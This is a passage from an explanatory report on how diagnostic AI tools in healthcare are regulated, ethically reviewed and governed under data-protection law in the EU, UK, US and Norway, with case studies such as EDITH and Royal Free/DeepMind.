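The 2026 amendments were a compromise that left devices in Section A. They allow the Commission to limit particular AI duties where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection, as long as protection does not fall. Machinery got more relief, since Parliament announced that it would face no overlapping rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the rest of the dispute to be settled mainly through the device-law reform.

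MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, presents the debate as being about how to regulate medical AI, not whether to. It supported Parliament's negotiating position on the AI amendments and stressed that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements for devices. The industry objects to duplication. Device makers already analyse risks, test software and monitor products after sale, and a second law on the same subjects can mean two sets of definitions and documents for one product. For a small company, the cost could delay a useful tool without making it safer.

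The argument is convincing for risk management and general software testing, where the two laws overlap heavily, but weaker for data governance and logging, because device law has no detailed requirements to duplicate.

Opponents fear that the protections would weaken or arrive late. Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, warns in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) of fragmentation, legal uncertainty and standards that differ between sectors. It adds that this uncertainty could slow the adoption of medical AI, because patients and doctors first have to trust that the systems are safe.

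Testing companies make a similar case. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) objected in September to the removal of medical devices from the AI Act alongside the device-law reform, which it called a "Sektor-Exit". TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies. These companies are skilled at finding unsafe products, but they also earn money from inspections, just as MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer inspections.

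Both sides say they want legal certainty, and whether moving devices out of Section A would provide it depends mostly on timing. If device law already had clear rules on training data, oversight and logs when devices left Section A, makers would have one rulebook and patients would lose little. Otherwise, there would be a period of unknown length without such rules. The delay to August 2028 gives legislators time to write them first. The reform would be stronger if devices could move only once those rules were in force.

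Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its response suggests that the committee's text still exempts devices from at least some of the Act's direct duties.

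After the committee's vote, Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the law changes. Until then, a maker has to prepare for the August 2028 duties without knowing whether they will be kept.

### The present route in the United Kingdom

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow European rules that the EU has since replaced. A maker prepares a clinical evaluation from published research, its own studies or both. If the product is in Class IIa or above, the maker also obtains a certificate from an approved body. The maker then puts a UKCA mark on the product and registers it with the MHRA.

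The MHRA supervises the approved bodies, investigates problems and can take unsafe products off the market. It does not assess the evidence when it registers an AI tool, and it does not normally decide whether a particular tool is accurate enough to sell.

Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark. A maker that holds an EU certificate can usually register the same product with the MHRA without a second assessment, so a notified body in Germany or the Netherlands may have accepted the evidence for a tool used in a British hospital. Northern Ireland follows EU device law directly.

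Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to collect data on their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so no general law requires the maker of a diagnostic tool to document what is in its training data or build in logs. An approved body may still ask about both when it judges whether the device is safe. A maker that also sells in the EU will probably build one version that meets the European rules, if those rules take effect.

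### Staged authorisation and the Commission's other proposals

On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations for a new framework. It had taken written evidence, held public deliberation events and consulted professionals, industry and groups that policymakers seldom hear from. Its remit covered devices, accountability, clinical practice and the governance of organisations that use AI. Its mission included safety, making the National Health Service the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and attracting investment. Those last two aims could conflict with requiring more evidence before sale.

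The most important of the 44 recommendations for diagnostic tools is staged authorisation. The regulator would first permit limited, supervised use while the maker gathered further evidence, and would grant full authorisation only if that evidence was good enough. At present, a device is either being tested in a study or on the market, where any hospital in the country can buy it. A middle stage would limit the number of patients exposed to an early mistake and let the maker learn how clinicians use the product.

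Limited use can answer some questions much better than others. Suppose a maker wants to introduce AI for breast screening, with results like those of the Swedish MASAI trial, where about 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that screening either found or missed. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, the maker would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

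women with cancer, or about 31,000 women screened. A few screening centres could supply that many, though the maker would then have to wait up to two years for the missed cancers to appear.

Showing that patients benefit would take far more participants than any limited stage could include. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in interval cancers as small as the one in MASAI. A regulator could reasonably use the first stage to check accuracy, failures and how staff respond, but it would have to decide in advance what other evidence of benefit it would accept.

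The regulator would also need to set a deadline for the evidence and be willing to withdraw permission if it was poor or never came. Otherwise the first stage could become an easy way onto the market. Withdrawal gets harder with time, because hospitals that have reorganised their work around a tool will not want to lose it. Researchers met this problem when they could not silence the Epic model's alerts in order to test it.

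The government responded within four weeks. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations, identifies the first priorities and sets out initial steps for each.

Acceptance of the recommendations is a policy commitment and does not change what a maker has to do today. The 2002 regulations and their classes remain in force, and a maker cannot yet apply for a staged authorisation. The proposals to classify software by clinical risk and to look more closely at some Class I products are not in force either. Ministers can amend the device regulations without a new Act of Parliament, but they have to consult first and put the changes before Parliament. Some recommendations may need only new guidance and could take effect sooner. A new legal status between investigation and full sale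 would almost certainly need legislation.

That legislation would have to specify who decides whether a tool may move to the next stage. Under the present route, an approved body paid by the maker would decide. A regulator that imposes conditions and can withdraw permission would need more staff and expertise than one that mainly keeps a register. The law would also have to fit with the rules on research. If a maker collects evidence from patients during limited use, this may count as a study, and an ethics committee may have to approve it before the first patient takes part.

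## When must an ethics committee review a tool, and what does it examine?

An ethics committee must normally approve research on people before it starts. Ordinary care and most work to improve a hospital's own services do not need this approval. A hospital may therefore need a committee's permission to switch on a sepsis alarm as part of a study, even if another hospital can use the same alarm in ordinary care without permission.

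### Research, care and service improvement

The Common Rule, the US regulation for research that federal agencies carry out or fund, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Many American hospitals apply it to their other studies too. In the UK, the Health Research Authority (HRA) has an online questionnaire on whether a study assigns people to groups at random, whether it departs from accepted care, and whether its findings will apply elsewhere. A yes to any of these questions suggests that the study is research.

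The distinction between research and ordinary care rests on aims. A doctor should do what is best for the patient, but a researcher also wants an answer that will help other people, and may withhold a promising tool from half the patients to get it. A committee protects patients from that conflict. But the rule treats installing software to save staff time as ordinary care, even though the hospital also has an aim besides the patient's interest.

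Research is hard to distinguish from quality improvement when a hospital measures the results of its own changes. In 2007, the US office that enforces the Common Rule objected to a project in Michigan's intensive care units, where staff followed a checklist of well-known hygiene steps to prevent infections. Because the team also collected data on the results, the office treated the project as research that needed fuller review. The team stopped collecting data until the office let it resume in 2008.

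### Four ways to test the same tool

A hospital that is interested in a tool for finding lung nodules can test it on stored X-rays, run it silently, compare randomly assigned patients, or launch it and measure what happens. The usual position is:

| Activity | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on stored records | Outside the Common Rule if researchers cannot identify the patients; often exempt if they can | NHS research approval, but usually no ethics committee if researchers cannot identify the patients | Not normally a clinical investigation; national research rules apply |
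| Silent trial | Ethics committee, usually with a waiver of consent | Ethics committee if it is research; none if the hospital is only checking the tool for itself | Ethics review under national rules; may count as a clinical investigation |
| Randomised trial | Ethics committee, plus the FDA for a significant-risk device | Ethics committee, plus notice to the MHRA if the device is not yet certified for that use | Ethics committee, plus an application to the national authority if the device is not yet certified |
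| Measured launch | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none if the hospital uses a certified device as intended |

Data-protection law separately determines whether anyone may use the records.

The FDA's rules on device investigations apply regardless of who pays for the study. If a device poses a significant risk, the sponsor needs both a committee's approval and the agency's permission, called an investigational device exemption. For other devices, the committee's approval is usually enough, and the duties on consent, records and monitoring are lighter. The sponsor proposes the risk category, but the committee can disagree, so an American committee assesses the device as well as the study.

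Some diagnostic devices are exempt from most of these requirements, but an ethics committee must still review them. To qualify for the exemption, a device must be non-invasive, and doctors must confirm its result with an established test. A nodule-detection tool could qualify if all its findings go to a radiologist, but a screening device could not if people are sent home based on its result alone.

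EU law defines a clinical investigation as any systematic investigation involving people that assesses a device's safety or performance. For uncertified software in Class IIa or IIb, the study can usually start once the national authority has accepted the application as complete, provided no ethics committee has objected. Studies of Class III devices need the authority's authorisation.

These rules can discourage good evaluation. Introducing a tool ward by ward in alphabetical order probably counts as service improvement. If the hospital chooses the order by lot, the project is more likely to count as research, because the HRA asks about random assignment. Patients face the same tool in both cases, but only the random order allows a fair comparison between wards.

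### What the committee examines

The committee first checks the study's scientific design, because a poorly designed study exposes people to risk without producing a reliable answer. For the nodule reader, it would check that the researchers have frozen the software, chosen a sound reference standard and planned to include enough patients with nodules.

The committee then weighs the risks that the study adds to ordinary care against the likely benefits. A tool can cause physical harm even if it has no contact with the patient. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public* on EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, the AI may lead to more women being recalled for tests, and those recalled only because of the trial will receive extra radiation. A silent trial adds no tests, so its main risk is to privacy.

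Fair selection concerns who bears the risks and who could benefit. A company should not test its tool only on patients at a public hospital if it plans to sell the tool only to private clinics. Leaving groups out can also be unfair, because nobody will know how well the tool works for them.

The protocol should also include rules for stopping the trial early. An independent monitoring group usually examines the results at set points. Testing for a difference five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, so each early test needs a stricter threshold. A software trial also needs a rule for faults and unplanned updates.

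Finally, the committee examines who would profit from the tool. In the PROTEUS trial, for instance, the lead researcher had founded the company that made the software. A committee can ask researchers to tell participants about such a financial interest and to have someone without a stake in the company analyse the results.

### Consent, and when a committee can waive it

Participants normally have to agree to take part after hearing what the study involves. Under the Common Rule, a committee can waive consent if the study meets five conditions:

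- The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without identifiable data, if they use such data.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- The researchers will tell participants about the study afterwards where appropriate.

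The FDA adopted the same conditions for the studies it regulates in a rule that took effect in January 2024.

The silent trial at Mass General Brigham fits these conditions well. Asking for consent in nearly 200,000 encounters would have been unworkable. It might also have biased the results, because people too ill to answer are the most likely to have sepsis.

A trial in which doctors see the tool's output is harder to justify as minimal risk, but many such trials receive consent waivers. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* warns that patients may then take part without knowing it, because nothing in the consultation reveals the AI. It argues that researchers should at least tell patients when a trial uses their data and may affect clinical decisions. This seems right, because a notice takes little effort and does not shrink or skew the sample as individual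 consent can.

When researchers develop a model under a waiver of consent, *Data Procurement and Consent* (Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, 2023) suggests that hospitals tell patients in general terms how they use data. When researchers do ask for consent, the model may change after the patient signs. *Decoding Informed Consent* (JMIR Publications), a study of consent forms from registered AI trials, recommends giving participants an update if that happens. It also recommends that the forms explain what happens to participants' data if they withdraw.

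### When a silent trial finds something

A silent trial can protect patients from a bad tool because clinicians don't use the tool's predictions in their care. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one on a model that predicts which babies with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

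But withholding the tool's results from doctors is uncomfortable when the tool may be right. If it flags a patient whom the doctors believe to be well, the researchers may have information that could save the patient's life.

In the trial by Dutta and colleagues, most of the sepsis model's warnings would have been false. Passing them all on to doctors would have ended the silent trial and put an untested alarm into use. Researchers also usually learn which warnings were right only after doctors have found the sepsis themselves.

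The nodule reader is different, because a missed nodule may still be treatable weeks later. If the experts who provide the reference standard confirm a nodule that the hospital's radiologist missed, the researchers should tell the patient's doctor. The warning then rests on the experts' judgement, not on an unproven tool. The protocol should name the person who will contact the doctor and set a deadline for the expert reading, because a cancer could go untreated for months if the experts read all the films at the end of the year.

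Melissa McCradden, who leads Project CANAIRI, a collaboration writing guidance on silent trials, told mivision that she would like these trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. Quick review would then be important, because a full committee meeting for every hospital's silent trial would delay the safest kind of live test. Someone still has to check the plans for protecting privacy and handling urgent findings.

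### Consent when whole clinics are randomised

If a trial assigns whole clinics to use a tool or not, a patient who declines to join may still see a doctor who is using it. A consent form should therefore separate refusing the tool from refusing to let researchers use one's data. The clinic's manager can agree to let the clinic take part, but under the Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical recommendations for these trials, the manager cannot consent on the patients' behalf. The clinicians may be participants too, since the trial measures their work, and they need protection from employer pressure.

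An ethics committee in Cambridge approved EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening, in November 2025, and the HRA's *News and updates* (2026) announced its launch on 24 November 2026. Its target is 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The trial uses opt-out consent and randomly assigns clinic days to different ways of reading mammograms, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. On some days, two experts read the mammograms without AI. On others, the AI either checks for cancers that an expert has missed or sorts the images beforehand, so that one expert reads those it rates as low-risk and two read the rest.

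Each woman's invitation letter contains a link to information about the trial. She can opt out by phone or email, when booking, or at the appointment, and two experts will then read her images without AI. If she opts out later, the AI may already have influenced the reading, but the researchers will leave her data out of the results.

If a woman has already used the NHS's national opt-out from sharing data for research, the researchers will not collect her data, but the AI may still read her mammogram unless she objects to that separately.

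Opt-out consent makes a trial of this size feasible and keeps the sample similar to the population that attends screening. But a woman who never opens the link takes part without having agreed. The approach is easier to defend here because at least one expert looks at every image and women can refuse with one phone call.

The same design might not be lawful everywhere. EU drug law allows simplified consent for some low-risk trials that randomise whole groups, but EU device law has no such provision and waives prior consent only in emergencies.

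### Do committees understand AI?

A committee can approve a poor protocol if nobody on it recognises data leakage or a badly chosen threshold. Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees*, interviewed members of all seven Swiss cantonal committees. The members had little experience of reviewing big data research, lacked expertise in data science and were unsure how to reduce the risks. The interviews show how members saw their own abilities but don't measure how often they made bad decisions. The study also predates most medical uses of language models.

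An expert panel convened by Nichol (2026) agreed on recommendations for trials of autonomous AI. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the HRA promises training for committee members, based on feedback from them and from staff about the AI applications they receive. Bringing in an outside specialist for difficult protocols would probably help sooner than training thousands of volunteer members.

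### Tools that no ethics committee sees

Mass General Brigham's researchers needed an ethics committee's approval to run the Epic Sepsis Model where it could not affect anyone's care. A hospital would not normally need approval to switch on the same model's alerts as a service change, although this can do more harm because the alerts can lead doctors to give antibiotics or order tests.

A regulator's authorisation does not replace ethical review. Some tools don't need authorisation. For those that do, the regulator assesses whether the device is safe and performs as its maker states, but not whether a particular hospital will use it fairly. A retinal screening system may be accurate and still do little good in a district with no eye specialist to treat the people it refers.

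Accurate predictions can even cause injustice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future spending well, and equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

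Research ethics committees might not have caught the problem either. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A committee could therefore approve a test of the software's accuracy without considering who would lose out once hospitals used it.

Some hospitals now have their own AI committees that review tools before launch. These committees can examine service changes that a research ethics committee never sees, but they are less independent than one because their members work for the institution that wants the tool.

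Three secretaries of state asked for the HRA's two-year plan in a joint letter, according to *New two-year plan to support safe use of AI* (2026). By 2028, the HRA intends to update its decision tool and clarify which AI activities are research. That should spare hospitals unnecessary applications and keep researchers from guessing wrong. However, one stated purpose is to keep activities that are not research free from unnecessary review, so the plan will not bring more hospital launches before a committee. In September 2026, the HRA (2026) described the boundaries between research, innovation and care as increasingly blurred.

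Some ethicists would change how much review each activity gets. Applied Clinical Trials' *Full informed consent questioned* reports a commentary in which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy Kass argue that some research does not need full informed consent. They say current practice often protects patients too much from research that hardly affects them, and too little from errors in ordinary care. They were not writing about AI, but their argument closely fits the sepsis example.

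A short review based on risk, however the activity is labelled, would suit diagnostic tools better than the present rule. It need not be slow. UK committees took an average of 29 days to review commercial studies in 2025, against a target of 60, according to the NHS R&D Forum's *Applications reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). The number of reviews is a bigger obstacle than their speed. UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies that year. If 200 hospital organisations each launched five tools a year, reviewing every launch separately would add 1,000 applications, increasing the total by about a quarter. One national review for each tool and use, with a brief local check, would avoid most of the repetition.

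### What WHO and India's research council ask

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles that apply beyond the participants in a study: protecting autonomy, promoting well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. Sustainability covers a tool's environmental impact and its effect on health workers' jobs, which a research ethics committee would not usually examine.

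In 2024, WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. WHO asks developers to involve patients and clinicians from the early stages of design. It also asks governments to require independent audits and impact assessments after a model is released on a large scale, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such an audit could have revealed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found only when they compared how ill the selected patients were.

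The 2023 guidelines of the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) require clinical and field validation before anyone uses an AI tool on patients, and call for humans to remain in control of medical decisions. They also treat unequal access to digital technology as an ethical problem. A tool that works only with a recent smartphone could fail on that point even if a trial had shown it to be accurate.

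The WHO and ICMR documents contain better questions about justice than most device laws do, but neither organization can stop a hospital from launching a tool. The documents' influence depends on whether regulators, funders and hospitals adopt the recommendations.

### Must doctors tell patients that they are using AI?

Outside research, whether patients must be told about the use of AI depends on the place and the tool. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The EU's AI Act requires makers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine. Its broader duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic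 devices.

The UK has no general duty of this kind. A 2015 Supreme Court judgment, *Montgomery*, requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, and reasonable alternatives to the proposed treatment. This requirement might cover an AI that makes a diagnosis alone, but it is less likely to cover software that gives a radiologist a second opinion.

Patients want to know more than the law now guarantees. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the National Commission heard from over 12,000 people, many of whom wanted to be told when AI played a part in their care. The Commission recommended a new expectation that patients be informed, in proportion to the use. But telling patients about a tool does not make it safer, and when 78 members of the public discussed the subject in depth over several workshops, their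 top priority was accuracy.

Opponents of routine disclosure argue that doctors do not describe every instrument they use, and that patients who receive notices at every appointment will stop reading them. This is a good argument against asking for a signature each time an AI sharpens an image. It is much weaker when the software determines whether a human will look at a scan, because a patient might reasonably want to refuse that use of it.

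Patients can meaningfully refuse a tool only if the hospital can still offer care without it. In EDITH, this requires keeping a second expert available. If 1% of the women opted out, two experts would have to read about 6,600 women's mammograms without AI, which is manageable. It would be harder if many more women opted out, or if the screening service later employed fewer radiologists because it relied on the software. The trial will also study why women opt out.

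## What does data-protection law require when a tool is tested and used?

Anyone using patients' records must comply with data-protection law, even when an ethics committee has approved the use. The law also covers uses that no ethics committee reviews, such as a hospital checking a tool on its own stored X-rays. The main data-protection law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Norway applies it too, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.

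### The GDPR step by step

The GDPR protects personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. It does not cover anonymous data, but removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals*, written for NHS staff who handle data questions, gives the example of a record that combines a local area, a rare disease and a very young age, which together could identify the patient.

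A hospital that wants to test a nodule reader starts by writing down its purpose, because the legal grounds depend on that purpose. It needs a general legal basis, which for a public hospital is usually its public task. It also needs a specific ground for using health data, which the GDPR otherwise prohibits. These grounds include care and the running of health services, public health, research, and explicit consent, though consent is rarely practical for thousands of old films.

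The hospital then works out who is the controller and who is a processor. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor only follows the controller's instructions. A supplier that runs its tool on the hospital's films for the hospital's test is normally a processor. If it also keeps the films to improve its product, it is using them for its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds.

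The controller must sign an agreement with the supplier, which acts as processor, requiring it to process the data only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, and return or delete the data when the service ends.

Before a high-risk use begins, the hospital, as data controller, must complete a data-protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and how the hospital will reduce them. The GDPR specifically requires one for large-scale use of health data. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the hospital must consult the data-protection authority before starting.

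### Automated decisions and patients' rights

The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect someone. When such a decision uses health data, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Autonomous retinal screening probably falls under this restriction, because a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight.

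Data-protection law usually does not treat a tool's advice to a radiologist as an automated decision, as long as the radiologist really makes the decision. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence* calls for human review that is "substantial and not just a token gesture". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a sepsis score that nurses routinely follow.

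On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced its version of these rules on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rules generally banned such decisions, with exceptions, while the new ones permit them with safeguards. This does little to loosen the rules for diagnostic tools, because the new law keeps the tighter conditions for significant decisions based on health data.

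Patients have a right to know how a hospital uses their data and to see their records. They can also object to some uses or ask for deletion, but the law allows exceptions, such as when deletion would seriously impair research. Deleting a scan does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

### A hospital's own validation in Norway

The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) explains how these steps apply when a hospital validates a tool itself. For example, if a hospital has bought a CE-marked tool that detects fractures, the directorate recommends testing it locally, because the CE mark does not guarantee good results on the hospital's own patients and equipment.

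The hospital will typically be the controller under the GDPR. Norwegian health law also imposes a duty of confidentiality, so the hospital needs both a legal basis under the GDPR and an exemption from that duty. Checking that the tool maintains or improves care can count as internal quality assurance, for which the law provides an exemption. Hospitals that buy a tool together and need to share records may need a different exemption.

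The supplier often helps with the test, usually as a processor, and it must have a data-processing agreement with the hospital before it processes any personal data. The hospital then tests the tool on data that represent its patients. If the tool performs badly for one group, the hospital has to plan how that group will get proper care.

Helsedirektoratet accepts a smaller test if a hospital with similar patients, the same equipment and comparable procedures has already validated the tool. A more autonomous tool needs a larger test. Helsedirektoratet wants hospitals to repeat some or all of the validation after each update, so it makes sense for the impact assessment and the supplier's agreement to cover repeat tests from the start.

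### HIPAA in the United States

The US has no general federal data-protection law like the GDPR. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health-care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. It generally does not cover chatbot companies when patients upload their own records.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can use patient records for treatment and for its own operations without patients' authorisation. Operations include quality improvement, unless the main aim is to produce generalizable knowledge. A hospital can therefore run a sepsis alarm and check how well it works locally without asking patients.

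Research normally requires each patient's signed authorisation. An ethics committee or a separate privacy board can waive this if the study poses minimal risk to privacy and could not practicably be done without the waiver or without the data. The researchers need a plan to protect identifiers and destroy them as early as possible.

HIPAA does not apply to de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographical areas, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

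Neither method removes the risk completely. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it had an AUC of 0.99. Someone who has an X-ray with a patient's name on it might therefore find that patient's other X-rays in a supposedly anonymous collection, along with any diagnoses attached to them.

Patients may also have little recourse. The University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google patient records for research on prediction models. The records had no names but included dates of care and doctors' notes. A patient sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the dates with its location data. An appeal court dismissed the case in 2023 because he had not shown that he was harmed.

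### The duty of confidentiality in the United Kingdom

British hospitals must also respect the common law duty of confidentiality. A hospital can comply with the UK GDPR and still breach this duty, which continues after a patient's death, when the UK GDPR no longer applies. According to *NHS England's protection of patient data*, the agency cannot pass on confidential records unless the recipient has a basis under the common law duty to receive them.

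When a hospital uses a tool in a patient's own care, the patient's consent is implied. Using the patient's record to develop a tool for other patients is a different purpose. If the people doing that work could identify the patients, they need explicit consent or "section 251 support" under the National Health Service Act 2006. They apply for this support to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers whether the use is in the public interest and whether each item of data is necessary. The HRA makes the final decision for research, and the health secretary for other uses.

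The same activity can therefore need different permissions:

| Activity | GDPR ground for health data | UK duty of confidentiality | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a patient's scan for that patient's care | Health care | Implied consent | Treatment; no authorisation |
| Checking a tool on the hospital's own patients | Usually the running of health services | Usually implied consent if the care team does it; otherwise anonymous data or section 251 | Operations; no authorisation |
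| Research on stored records | Research | Explicit consent, anonymous data or section 251 | Authorisation, waiver or de-identified data |

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that recent reforms give British organisations much more freedom to reuse personal data for AI development. Hospitals will benefit less than other organisations because the duty of confidentiality still applies.

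### Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known British case concerns a test of Streams, an app meant to alert doctors to acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, signed an agreement with Google UK to let Google's AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning, but the legal questions would have been the same for an AI tool.

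According to Sprintlaw, the records identified people who, in the previous five years, had attended the trust's hospitals or had blood tests processed by its laboratories. DeepMind began processing records in November 2015, at first to test the app's safety. In April 2016, *New Scientist* published the agreement and reported that the data included HIV status and details of drug overdoses and abortions.

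Osborne Clarke's *Developing health apps* explains that the trust and DeepMind relied on implied consent because they regarded the work as direct patient care. There is some logic to this for a live service, which needs old blood results for many people because kidney injury shows up as a change from earlier results and a hospital cannot know who will be admitted next. But in 2015 doctors were not yet using Streams to treat anyone.

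The campaign group medConfidential complained in June 2016. In a letter to the trust, Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian (an independent adviser on patient data), welcomed such apps but insisted on transparency (Caldicott, 2016). In February 2017, she concluded that the trust had shared the data on an "inappropriate legal basis", according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

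The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. One shortcoming listed in ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) was that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. The regulator was also not persuaded that the test needed 1.6 million records. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the ICO also found that the contract did too little to limit what DeepMind processed and that nobody had completed a privacy impact assessment before the project began.

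The finding that DeepMind received too many records seems right. An accuracy study of a disease that affects 1% of patients might need about 13,900 people, less than 1% of the number whose records DeepMind received.

The regulator did not fine the trust or order it to stop using Streams. A fine was probably not possible, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), because the law then required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Instead, the trust promised to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete an impact assessment and commission an audit.

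The ruling was against the trust alone, because the 1998 Act placed its duties on controllers and DeepMind was a processor. DeepMind (2017) stressed this but admitted that it also needed to reflect on its own actions. The UK GDPR now places some duties directly on processors too.

The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, found in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful. Connell and colleagues (2019) found no step change in patients' kidney recovery after the app and a new care team were introduced, so the benefit to patients remained uncertain.

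In 2022, a patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court rejected the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 11 December 2024. A claim of this kind requires everyone in the group to have the same interest, but Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that not every member could show a realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy or a serious enough intrusion. The judgment was about whether so many different people could sue together, and did not overturn the regulator's findings.

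### Collecting less data or testing on everyone

The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. But a test on too few people can miss a tool's failure in a small group of patients. If an ethnic group makes up 2% of patients and 1% of that group have nodules, a hospital would need about 695,000 consecutive patients to find the 139 group members with nodules required for a reasonably precise estimate of the tool's sensitivity in that group.

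The hospital could instead test the tool on 13,900 consecutive patients and add enough people from the smaller group to bring that group to 13,900 as well, for a total of about 27,500. It would still have to search a much larger pool, probably with other hospitals, but far fewer full records would enter the test. The drawback is that the hospital would have to use patients' ethnic origin to choose the additional people, and the GDPR protects that information as strictly as health data.

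The EU's AI Act allows this for detecting and correcting bias, but only where it is strictly necessary. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* sets out six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
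- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The condition on other parties seems to prevent a hospital that finds a problem from sending the sensitive data to the maker under this permission, although the hospital could still send results for each group. Deleting the data also makes it harder to check whether an update has brought the bias back.

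The permission already applies, so that makers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin in August 2028. It does not require hospitals to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data-protection authorities asked legislators in January 2026 to keep the strict-necessity requirement, and the final text keeps it. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use ethnic and health data to monitor equality of treatment.

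### Bringing the tool to the data

DeepMind received identifiable records for its test. A hospital can often avoid sharing such records by running the tool on its own computers and giving the maker only the results. Helsedirektoratet points hospitals to free software from Epic for testing models locally.

Several hospitals can combine their results without sharing records. Suppose a tool finds nodules in 52 of 58 affected patients at one hospital, 41 of 46 at another and 31 of 35 at a third. The combined sensitivity is

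$$\frac{52 + 41 + 31}{58 + 46 + 35} = \frac{124}{139} = 89.2\%$$

An AUC across all three hospitals would be harder to calculate because it requires comparing patients' scores between hospitals. The maker may also need to see the missed films to learn why its tool failed. The GDPR still applies to a local test because the hospital is using personal data, but far fewer people can see the records.

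Under the European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025, companies and researchers will be able to apply to a national body for access to most kinds of health data from March 2029, including for testing medical AI. They will work on the data in a secure computing environment and be allowed to take out only anonymous results. Patients will have a right to opt out, which could make the data less representative if some groups opt out more often than others.

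### Proposed changes to the GDPR

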